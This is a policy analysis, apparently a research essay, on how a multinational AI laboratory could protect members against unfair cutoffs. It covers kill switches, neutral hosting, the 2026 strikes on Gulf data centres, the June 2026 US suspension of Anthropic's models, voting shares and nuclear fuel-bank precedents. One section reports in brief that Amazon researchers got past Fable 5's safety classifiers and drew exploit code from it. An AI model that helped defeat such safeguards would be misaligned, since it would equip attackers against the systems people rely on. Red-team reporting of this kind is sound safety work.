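Forethought's proposal gives every founder access to the kill switches but leaves unclear whether one government could use a switch alone. If so, any of the nine founders could cut off the other eight. B might join to protect itself from policy changes in Washington, but it would then also be exposed to policy changes in Wellington and Seoul.

Even rare mistakes add up when any one founder can stop the service. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 1% chance per year of stopping it wrongly, through an error, a rogue official or a political crisis, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one wrongful stop is then 8.6% in a year and about 36% over five years. If four founders had to act together, the chance would be close to one in a million per year. Real crises are not independent, since an argument that angers one ally often angers several, so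 the true chance of four acting together would be higher. But requiring several governments to agree would still prevent one government's bad decision from stopping the service.

Four founders would be a natural threshold for a shutdown in Forethought's group, because four can already refuse to unlock the weights. The eight founders other than the United States could reach that threshold without American help. Britain alone, for example, could not shut down hospitals in Japan over a trade dispute.

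The switch also has to work in a building that someone else controls. If it works by sending a signal to stop, soldiers could cut the cable first. Chips that need regular permission to keep running would stop if the cable were cut, but they would also stop if the cable or the office sending the permissions failed. Scher and colleagues mention both designs among the ways to make it harder for a country to leave their proposed halt on superintelligence. The United States and China could install switches that let either permanently shut off the other's chips, or all new AI chips could have hardware locks that need approval from several parties, who would stop approving a country's chips if it withdrew. They left both out of their draft, which includes only minimal deterrents.

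Permanent destruction would be a strange way for a joint laboratory to settle a membership dispute, because it would punish the members who stayed. A temporary stop would be enough while they worked out what had happened. A kill switch also cannot recall weights that someone has already copied. If the United States planned a takeover, it could copy the weights first and run them on chips that the other founders had never touched.

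When a founder left, the others would need to cancel its switch along with its other credentials. If they did this on the day the founder gave notice, it would lose its protection while its ministries still relied on the service. If they waited until it had gone, a government angry enough to leave could still stop everyone's access throughout the notice period.

### Putting the laboratory on neutral ground

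Neutral custody relies more on law than on hardware. An international organisation usually signs a host-state agreement with the country where it works. CERN has such agreements with Switzerland and France, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has one with Kazakhstan for its reserve of reactor fuel. These agreements commonly bar local police from entering the organisation's premises without the consent of its head. They also protect its property and records from search and seizure, and its staff from prosecution for official acts.

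Estonia has applied a similar idea to government data. In June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important databases, such as its population and land registers, in a data centre there. If an invasion or cyberattack disabled the computers in Estonia, the state could keep working from the copies. People call the site a data embassy, but it is separate from Estonia's diplomatic mission. Diplomatic law protects a mission's premises, and it was doubtful whether this covered a server room elsewhere. The two governments therefore agreed that the room would also be inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials would need Estonia's permission to enter.

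A joint laboratory could ask for the same terms. If it got them and put its servers in Luxembourg, Luxembourg's courts and police could not lawfully order the staff to hand over the weights or disconnect B. A departing member would have nothing on its own territory to seize. This is an advantage over Forethought's plan, in which the most powerful founder would have half of the computers.

Immunity would not physically stop a government from taking the weights. In April 2024 Ecuador's police forced their way into the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice-president, although embassies have some of the strongest legal protection of any buildings. Mexico broke off relations and sued, but it could not undo the arrest. A government that copied the laboratory's weights might likewise be willing to face a lawsuit. Luxembourg has more reason to respect the laboratory's immunity, because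 part of its economy depends on keeping other people's money and data safe. However, it might also be easier for a larger country to pressure.

The data embassy is also a limited precedent because Estonia owns the data, uses it for its own purposes and has no serious quarrel with its host. A joint laboratory would have several owners, any of which might press the host to act against another. Its computers would be far bigger and run day and night.

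### What a neutral host depends on

A neutral country that hosts the laboratory may control little beyond the building. The most capable AI chips come mainly from American designers and Taiwanese factories, and the United States restricts their export. If it banned sales to the laboratory, the laboratory would gradually fall behind. If the laboratory relied on confidential computing, it would also depend on the manufacturers to vouch for their chips and supply security fixes.

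If an American cloud company ran the site, the site's location would offer even less protection. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order a company under their jurisdiction to produce data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The laboratory could instead own its machines and employ the operators directly, but its engineers' home governments could still threaten their families and careers. Teams of mixed nationality would help, as would a rule that the weights can be exported only by people from at least two countries acting together.

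Electricity is harder to diversify. Luxembourg imports most of its power, much of it from Germany. This doesn't matter much for Estonia's backups, which need only a few racks, but a large AI data centre can use as much electricity as a city. If Germany were a member, it could use the power supply to pressure the laboratory, and no host-state agreement with Luxembourg could prevent that. Other things being equal, a neutral host with plenty of its own power would be better.

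Two members might also go to war with each other. Under the Hague Convention of 1907 on neutrality in land war, a neutral state need not stop belligerents from using its telegraph and telephone lines, but any restrictions it imposes must apply equally to both sides. Nobody knows how a court would apply this to an AI service. If a similar rule applied, a neutral host state might have to let both members keep using the service or cut both off, whatever the laboratory's rules said about the aggressor.

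### When somebody attacks the building

Data centres can become targets. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the Geneva-based ICT4Peace Foundation, describes strikes on large data centres in the Gulf on the grounds that they supported one side's military operations. It dates the strikes to June 2026, but earlier reports show that they began in March. *Clouds of war*, published in April 2026 by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says drones attacked three Amazon data centres on 1 March. It calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting such commercial sites.

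Chan (2026) reports in *Iran’s revenge* that drones directly struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and another landed near a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power. Water used to fight the fires did further damage. Kahn (2026) reported disruption to banking and payments in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Stauffacher says the outages reached neighbouring states that had no part in the war.

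Amazon normally protects its customers by spreading a region's data centres over separate zones, but Chan notes that these are within 100 kilometres of each other. This protects better against a fire or power cut than against a war. In July, TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported a further attack, which Iran said it had carried out with cruise missiles. By September Amazon had given up on restarting several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). The company said it could no longer recover data in Bahrain that customers had not moved in time. Most customers in the Emirates had resumed work elsewhere from backups or copies.

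These attacks are only a partial guide to the danger a neutral laboratory would face. The Emirates and Bahrain host American forces, and both are within easy reach of Iranian missiles. Switzerland is in a very different position, but its neutrality would protect the laboratory less if members used the model to plan military operations. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, explains that infrastructure with both civilian and military uses can be a lawful target if it meets certain criteria. It adds that armed forces cannot reliably tell whether an enemy is using a large data centre, or how much.

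The laboratory could therefore ban military work at the neutral site and let inspectors verify the ban. Members that wanted AI for their armed forces would have to get it elsewhere, which would make membership less valuable to them. Even then, an enemy might not believe the inspectors.

A second site on another continent would protect the service better than any legal status. It would need enough chips to take over at short notice, which could nearly double the cost of running the service if those chips otherwise sat idle. The members could reduce this waste by using both sites every day. If one failed, they could delay less urgent work, such as research projects, to keep hospitals connected. The second site would also need a host that enemies of the first site could not easily pressure or attack.

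### Property that another country can confiscate

Scher and colleagues suggest another use of foreign territory, though they left this option out of their draft too. States could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew from the agreement. This would give the owner a reason to stay, and the other parties would not have to bomb or invade that state to remove its computers.

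In a joint laboratory, A might keep its licensed copy on its own machines in Norway. A would pay for the machines and decide which of its ministries used them, while Norwegian staff guarded the building. If A left the laboratory, Norway would deny it access to the machines. This would largely solve the problem of physical possession, because A's engineers would have no chance to insert an interposer. But A would lose much of what makes a national copy attractive, because its requests would cross a border and Norway could stop the service even when A had done nothing wrong.

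The plan also conflicts with the immunity that makes a data embassy work, because third-country siting requires a host that is ready to seize the machines, and a data embassy's host has promised never to do so. An agreement could combine the two by making the premises inviolable unless a named body, such as a court that neither A nor Norway controlled, ordered them closed. Norway would have to carry out such an order even against a friendly government, and refuse to close the site without one even if a powerful ally demanded it.

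## What happened when two frontier models were closed to foreign users in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals everywhere from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two newest models from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic, which hosted the models, objected, but that evening it switched both off for all its customers, including Americans. Fable 5 returned to the public after 19 days. The European Union's cybersecurity agency did not get access to Mythos 5 until September.

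### Three days on the market

Anthropic had spent the spring widening access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, its programme for trusted cyber defenders. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries would join the roughly 50 original partners. Anthropic did not name the new organisations, but CPO Magazine reported that NATO, Samsung and South Korea's internet security agency had confirmed they would take part. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was still negotiating. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, it was still unclear how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

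A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had classifiers (smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

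Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

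The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so blocking requests from abroad would not have been enough. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably check a user's nationality at the moment of each request, and therefore shut off both models for all users. Anthropic's older models kept working.

### Danger or quarrel?

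The government feared that hostile users would jailbreak the models and use them for cyberattacks. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

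Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. But it argued that no safeguards are perfect, and that requiring every company to withdraw models over flaws this small would stop new models from being released at all.

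These tests are good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, because Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at hacking than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic says nobody had found a jailbreak that broadly unlocked those abilities. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported its view that other models could already do what Amazon had demonstrated. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not properly weigh both cases.

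Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the two sides were already fighting over the label in court. This does not show that the June order was a reprisal, but a foreign ministry that lost access on 12 June could not tell whether the cause was a dangerous flaw, a political quarrel or both.

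In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that there had been no interagency review of the department's reasoning and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

### Americans first

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply it to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, which he called "trusted partners". Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

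Foreign partners had to wait. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. American officials had also worried that some Glasswing partners were too close to China, reportedly with a South Korean telecommunications company in mind. If that report is right, doubts about one company may have contributed to a restriction that affected every ally.

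Fable 5 needed a fix, so Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the service customers got back was slightly less useful. Anthropic says government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

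The company also promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait for those services to reconnect.

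| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners still under discussion |
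| By 10 September | The public, worldwide | Approved partners, now including ENISA |

Anthropic and the government negotiated these terms privately. Foreign customers took no part in the talks, although the outcome determined when their service would return and how it would behave.

### The allies at Evian

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were off. Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron of France led talks on the problem with the other leaders and with technology executives, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. They discussed a plan to make selected countries "trusted partners" with access to advanced American models. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that diplomats had told Reuters the plan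 would help G7 countries strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, presented access as a bargain between equals. She pointed out that the two sides' financial systems are connected and that Europe is becoming a leading market for AI in industry, as quoted in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Connected financial systems do give the United States a reason to want European banks well defended, but a weaker reason to give up control over who gets the models.

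Macron expected progress within weeks, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. In a more modest joint statement, the leaders pledged closer coordination and asked officials to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) notes that the summit did not address many countries' wish to control how American and Chinese digital products are used on their territory.

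No G7 access scheme seems to have followed by early December. The phrase "trusted partner" remained in use, but with a different meaning. Nine days after the summit, Lutnick applied it to American institutions, and by September it was the name of an American programme that gives companies advanced models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes places in the programme as highly sought after and its rules as unclear. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had begun choosing which organisations received the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously done themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

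Allies have instead obtained access case by case. On 10 September an EU spokesman confirmed that Anthropic had given ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). ENISA already had access to OpenAI's latest models, so it was not relying on a single supplier.

Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration later asked American developers not to show the institute unreleased models, but had dropped the request by 11 October. Two days after that report, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing frontier models, so it was unclear whether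 the framework restricted sharing them with foreign governments.

### Does an answer count as an export?

Before June 2026, American export law treated weights and hosted access very differently. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not weights that developers had published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and does not enforce it, although JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* noted in March 2026 that the text was still in the regulations.

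Even that rule did not cover people who only used a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that Kessler heads, had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that a foreigner who uses software in the cloud, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, has not received an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that companies had relied on these opinions ever since. Under that view, B's tax office could send letters to an American server without anyone exporting anything.

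Lutnick's order reversed this for two models. It drew on the idea of a "deemed export": if someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national, the law can treat this as sending it to that person's home country. The order treated access to either model as such a release.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is hard to reconcile with the regulations. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights, design or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The government could respond that users can distil a model from its answers, and Anthropic's complaints about Chinese developers would support that argument. But the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the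 source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make an answer a release.

The order was also unusually broad. One provision Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to Canadians and Germans as well. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access, and the firm sees this as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS did not yet have that power.

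Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the order was lawful. That uncertainty matters to a laboratory in the United States, whose founders might choose hosted access partly because exporting weights looks legally harder, then find that the government claims the same power over every request.

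China has proposed keeping the older distinction. Its commerce ministry published draft export controls on AI in October 2026 that would cover deploying restricted models overseas but exempt access through websites, apps and APIs, according to AsiaOne. If the rules took effect unchanged, a laboratory in China might need permission to place a copy of a restricted model in a member state, but not to give that state hosted access. The ministry could later change the exemption, which would put members relying on it in much the same position as Anthropic's foreign customers.

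American policy seems to be less strict about models that nobody can withdraw after release. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that the new voluntary review would exempt American companies' open-weight models.

### If the host had been a joint laboratory

A joint laboratory could carry out some targeted cutoffs more precisely than Anthropic could. If it grouped accounts by member state, as suggested earlier, it could close B's accounts and leave everyone else's open. But the June order concerned people's nationality, and a German contractor may work in a Japanese ministry. Given the same wording and deadline, the laboratory might also have had to switch the model off for everyone.

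Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to both models along with its customers, and waited two weeks for permission to use Mythos 5 again. A laboratory run by several states would employ far more foreigners in its most important posts, perhaps as a deliberate safeguard for the weights. An order like Lutnick's would lock them out and leave the host country's citizens in charge of the machines.

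Locked national copies would have reduced the disruption. A copy running on 30-day licences, renewed daily, would have kept working throughout the 19-day suspension, even if the order had barred the laboratory from sending renewals. If a member had renewed only when each licence ran out, its copy would have needed at least 19 days left on its licence on 12 June to outlast the suspension. The chance of that is 11 in 30, or about 37%.

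The suspension is a poor guide to how much a cutoff would hurt. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so hardly anyone could have made a hospital or tax system depend on it, and customers could return to the Anthropic models they had used the week before. Cyber defenders had more to lose because they were racing to find flaws before attackers did. A state that had used one hosted model for years and lost every version of it at once would be harmed far more than either group.

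Washington also may or may not treat a joint laboratory as it treated Anthropic. Anthropic is subject to American law, and its foreign customers had no treaty with the United States, no vote on the order and no established way to appeal. The members of a laboratory could have all three. They could also withhold money, researchers or chip-making equipment if the host government broke its word. Those threats might have made Lutnick hesitate, or he might have judged the danger serious enough to act anyway. In an emergency, officials in the host country would still feel pressure to restore service to their own ministries and companies first, so the other members would be wise to agree beforehand on the order in which access returns.

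## What rules could prevent unfair cutoffs?

A member might lose access because it has decided to leave, it has broken the rules, the model has a dangerous flaw, or its government has quarrelled with the host's over something unrelated. One procedure could not suit all four cases. A procedure that gave an accused member time for a proper defence would be too slow for a dangerous flaw, and a host government could easily abuse a faster one in a quarrel.

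### Different rules for different cases

The table gives one possible set of rules. Negotiators could change any of the periods without changing the basic design. The panel would be a small standing body of judges and technical experts whom the members appoint in advance.

| | Voluntary withdrawal | Proven breach | Urgent safety suspension | Unrelated political dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | None needed | An offence listed in the agreement, such as stealing weights | Specific evidence that continued use could soon cause serious harm | None; the agreement forbids the cutoff |
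| Notice | 12 months | Written charges and 60 days to reply or put things right | None, but written reasons within 24 hours | Does not arise |
| Who decides | The departing state | The panel on the facts, the other members on the penalty | The laboratory's duty officer | Nobody |
| Time limit | Access ends after the notice period | Review every six months, and an end once the member has put things right | 7 days, or 30 if the panel agrees | Service must return at once |
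| Appeal | Arbitration over money and data | Arbitration before the penalty starts | Panel hearing within 48 hours | Panel order within 48 hours |
| Hospitals and other civilian users | Up to six more months | Basic service continues | An older model takes over | Reserve computers take over |

A state that leaves voluntarily chooses when to leave. Twelve months' notice, the period Scher and colleagues propose for their treaty, would give B time to move its ministries to another model. B might also use the time to collect material for distillation, so the laboratory could hold B's quota at its average for the previous year.

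When a member is accused of a breach, the panel should decide what happened and the other members should decide what to do about it, because governments that vote on facts may simply support their friends. If the panel found that B broke the rules, the other members could choose a penalty, starting with the accounts involved. For example, if a military institute had used the model to design a banned weapon, the laboratory could close the institute's accounts without cutting off B's tax office. If waiting for an appeal was too dangerous, the laboratory could use its emergency power in the meantime.

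In an emergency, the duty officer must be able to act within minutes and without warning, since a warning could help an attacker. To limit this power, the officer should restrict only what the evidence concerns, and should treat all users alike if the flaw affects them all. A host government will think harder about whether the danger is real if it has to close the model to its own ministries too. The June 2026 order would have broken the rules on equal treatment and written reasons.

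The agreement should rule out cutoffs over trade, migration or a refusal to join a war, and stop members from imposing the same cutoffs through their own export controls. However, the laboratory could not promise to ignore binding Security Council sanctions, because Article 103 of the United Nations Charter gives obligations under the Charter priority over those under other treaties.

A bigger difficulty is that almost any government that cuts off access for political reasons will say it did so for security. The host should therefore have to prove that a permitted ground exists, so that B does not have to prove the host's motives.

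To protect hospitals and other essential civilian services, each member could list them in advance and give them separate credentials. The laboratory would cap those accounts at their normal use, so that an army could not move its work onto them during a dispute. A promise never to disconnect hospitals would weaken the laboratory's deterrent to leaving. Limiting that promise to six months after a voluntary exit would preserve more of the deterrent.

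### Voting power in Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's draft treaty, enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision and needs two-thirds of the votes. Votes are proportional to equity. The United States has 52% of the equity, the other eight founders share 15%, countries in good standing share 10%, and outside investors can buy the remaining 23%.

If all the equity counts, everyone except the United States has 48% of the votes, so no cutoff can pass without American support, including a cutoff of the United States itself. The United States and all the other founders together have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than the two-thirds needed.

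That margin is thin enough to help an accused founder. Suppose the eight hold equal shares of 1.875% each and one of them faces a cutoff. The United States and the other seven would together hold 65.1% and would need votes from others. Even if the accused could not vote and its shares were excluded from the total, they would have 66.4%, just below the required share.

Companies may buy shares but get no votes. The draft does not specify whether their shares count toward the equity total, and excluding them changes the result.

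| Equity that counts | United States | United States and all other founders |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| 77 points, without the 23 open to outside investors | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| 67 points, also without the 10 for countries in good standing | 77.6% | 100% |

If companies bought all 23 points and those points were not counted in votes, the United States could cut off any member by itself. Its share of the vote would reach exactly two-thirds once companies held 22 points. The United States could also have this power on the project's first day, before any company had invested. Investors buy their equity in stages, and if unsold equity has no vote, the United States starts with 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds.

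Forethought's main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, so the United States would have to persuade five other founders, however many votes it held. But the draft treaty leaves this test out. The main proposal does not include enforcement among its examples of major decisions, and ordinary matters need only a simple majority, which the United States has alone. To protect members properly, the founders would have to write both the founders' test and the rule on enforcement into the same treaty.

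Members would still need protection against orders that bypass the vote. An American official could use U.S. law to shut down the half of the project's computing in the United States, even if the other founders objected.

### What the original Intelsat promised

The satellite organisation that inspired Forethought's plan later limited its largest member's voting power. Its interim agreements gave the American participant about 61% of the votes. The permanent agreement, which governments signed in 1971, allowed no board member to cast more than 40%.

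Article III of that agreement made it Intelsat's main objective to provide satellite capacity for international telephone and similar services to all areas of the world without discrimination. Article V required Intelsat to charge all applicants the same rate for the same type of use. Countries that had not joined could also buy capacity.

Under Article XVI, a member could leave three months after giving written notice. If a member state appeared to have broken its obligations, the Assembly of Parties could treat it as having withdrawn, after considering its side of the case. This decision needed two-thirds of those present and voting. Each state had one vote, so a large investment gave a government no extra power to expel another. A telecommunications operator that was three months late with its capital contributions or other payments automatically lost its rights until it paid.

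Customers cannot store a satellite link for later, just as they cannot store hosted AI. But Intelsat did not try to make members afraid of leaving. A country that withdrew could presumably keep buying capacity as an outsider, much as a former member in good standing could under Forethought's plan. A laboratory that copied these terms would treat states fairly partly by giving up a benefit it could take back from those that leave.

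### Promises of nuclear fuel

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear fuel. Many countries run reactors on low-enriched uranium, but few can produce it, and an enrichment plant can also make material for bombs. Suppliers would rather their customers not build such plants, but customers want to be sure that nobody will cut off their fuel.

In the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), an independent expert group warned that a state with enrichment plants might stop deliveries to gain leverage, for reasons unrelated to weapons. Before relying on a shared system, the group said, customers might demand several suppliers, reserve capacity for emergencies, and a timely, non-discriminatory way of deciding when to release replacement fuel. They might also demand a neutral process for judging whether a customer had kept its non-proliferation promises. A careful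 government might ask a joint laboratory for similar guarantees.

The best-known result of this debate is the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan. In 2006, according to Rauf (2015), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, offered $50 million of Warren Buffett's money if the IAEA raised another $100 million. The IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010, and Kazakhstan signed the agreement to host it in 2015. The planned stock of 90 tonnes would supply about three reactor reloads, while the market provides more than 380 a year. The bank held its full 90 tonnes in April 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan and IAEA agreement to strengthen nuclear cooperation* (2023). The IAEA has described a separate Russian reserve of 120 tonnes, which Russia would release at the request of the agency's Director General.

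The IAEA's *Use of LEU stored at the bank* sets out the conditions for drawing on the stock in Kazakhstan:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of fuel to a nuclear power plant.
- The state cannot get fuel from the market, another government or any other source.
- The IAEA's latest inspection report found no diversion of declared nuclear material.
- The IAEA's board is not considering any problem with inspections in that state.
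- The state has a comprehensive inspection agreement that will cover the supplied fuel.

The Director General decides whether a request qualifies. The state then pays the full cost of restocking the bank, so the bank protects it against shortages but not high prices. None of the conditions concerns the state's wider foreign policy.

An earlier version of the plan depended more on motive, because it covered disruptions unrelated to technical or commercial considerations. The Carnegie Endowment (2009), an American think tank, doubted that the Director General could judge this. The IAEA does not know what private fuel contracts contain and cannot say with authority whether a party has broken them, so a supplier could disguise a political cutoff as a contract dispute. The current conditions depend mainly on whether exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply, although in the IAEA's *Remarks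 at Signing of the Host State Agreement* the Director General still described the bank as protection against a "non-commercial disruption". A laboratory's panel would also struggle to judge motives, which is another reason to put the burden of proof on the host.

NTI argues that published criteria and a neutral judge give states real assurance, but adds that some states the IAEA has criticised, such as Iran, may not regard it as neutral. A state also becomes ineligible while the IAEA's board, made up of 35 governments, is still considering a problem. If a laboratory adopted that rule, B's rivals could suspend its access merely by opening an inquiry, so only a finding by the panel should be grounds for suspension.

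### Promises by the supplier and the host

Britain proposed a different assurance, in which the supplier's government promises not to interfere with a fuel contract. Under the model treaty in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011), that government may revoke an export licence only if its international obligations or published licensing standards require it. It must suspend the licence whenever the IAEA cannot confirm that the customer still meets the conditions.

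This would make it harder for an official to invent a reason for a cutoff at short notice. But the model treaty does not fix the standards at signing, so the supplier could publish stricter ones and then apply them. The treaty lasts for at most three years, and the parties settle disputes by negotiation unless they agree on another method. The host of a joint laboratory should promise more, including that later changes to its export law will not reduce existing members' access.

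Kazakhstan has made a fairly strong promise of this kind. The IAEA's *Accord entre l’Agence internationale de l’énergie atomique et le gouvernement* (2017), the agreement for hosting the bank, exempts the agency's property from export bans and restrictions. An American host could make an equivalent promise about a model's answers, which would directly address the legal theory behind the June order.

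Suppliers can also keep control through their terms of sale. Rauf reports that some states wanted the IAEA to ask for their consent before passing on uranium they had sold to the bank. The agency's staff objected, because a bank that needs a supplier's permission gives little protection against that supplier. The laboratory would face the same problem if its chip maker or cloud contractor could veto service to particular members.

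The most persistent objection to fuel assurances was that they might erode states' right to enrich uranium. The 2005 expert group thought the IAEA would probably have to limit its guarantee to states that gave up their own enrichment and reprocessing. Developing countries resisted this kind of condition. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, their delegations refused in 2009 to support measures that could endanger their "inalienable and sovereign right" to develop a nuclear fuel cycle.

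When the IAEA's board approved the bank the next year, it stressed that the bank would not limit states' choices. The vote was 28 to none, with six abstentions, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*. South Africa, which had voted against the Russian reserve, abstained. Iran remained hostile to such schemes and called the British scheme's conditions "discriminative", Seed Daily reported.

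A joint laboratory would provoke a similar objection if members had to limit their own AI training, as they would in Forethought's plan. A state that accepts the limit needs a better guarantee than a state that can still build its own model. Stauffacher adds that many people in poorer countries think the nuclear powers never fully delivered the peaceful technology they promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so another promise of future access may not persuade them.

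### Iran and Eurodif

Iran's dispute over Eurodif shows how a voluntary exit can turn into a political quarrel. Eurodif enriched uranium at a plant in France for several countries that helped pay for it. The partners received fuel but not the enrichment technology, much as members of a joint laboratory might pay for a model whose weights they never receive. The 2005 expert group praised the arrangement for limiting the technology's spread.

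Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* describes Iran's dispute with France over the plant. In 1974 the shah lent $1 billion for the plant, which entitled Iran to buy 10% of its output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. After the 1979 revolution the new government cancelled the agreement, because Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at first. Iran wanted its loan back, while France claimed further payments for the cancelled orders.

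The two sides did not settle until the end of 1991, bringing Iran's total recovery to $1.6 billion, including interest. By then Iran wanted the uranium after all, but France refused to deliver it, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran was already under Western sanctions.

Iran had kept an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif throughout. Its atomic energy organisation owned 40% of a company that owned 25% of Eurodif, according to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007). Yet Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran. In a letter to the IAEA, Iran called this "very strange" for a shareholder and complained that American and German suppliers had also let it down, according to The Siasat Daily's *Iran to IAEA*.

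Iran cancelled the Eurodif agreement itself, so the case is a poor example of a supplier abandoning a loyal customer. Iran has a stronger complaint about the later refusal, but its contract had expired by then. A laboratory's founders could avoid such a dispute by stating whether an investor has a right to the service, how long that right lasts, and on what terms a former member may return. Iran used the episode to argue for producing all its own fuel, the outcome that Western governments most wanted to prevent.

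### Fuel can be stored, but a service cannot

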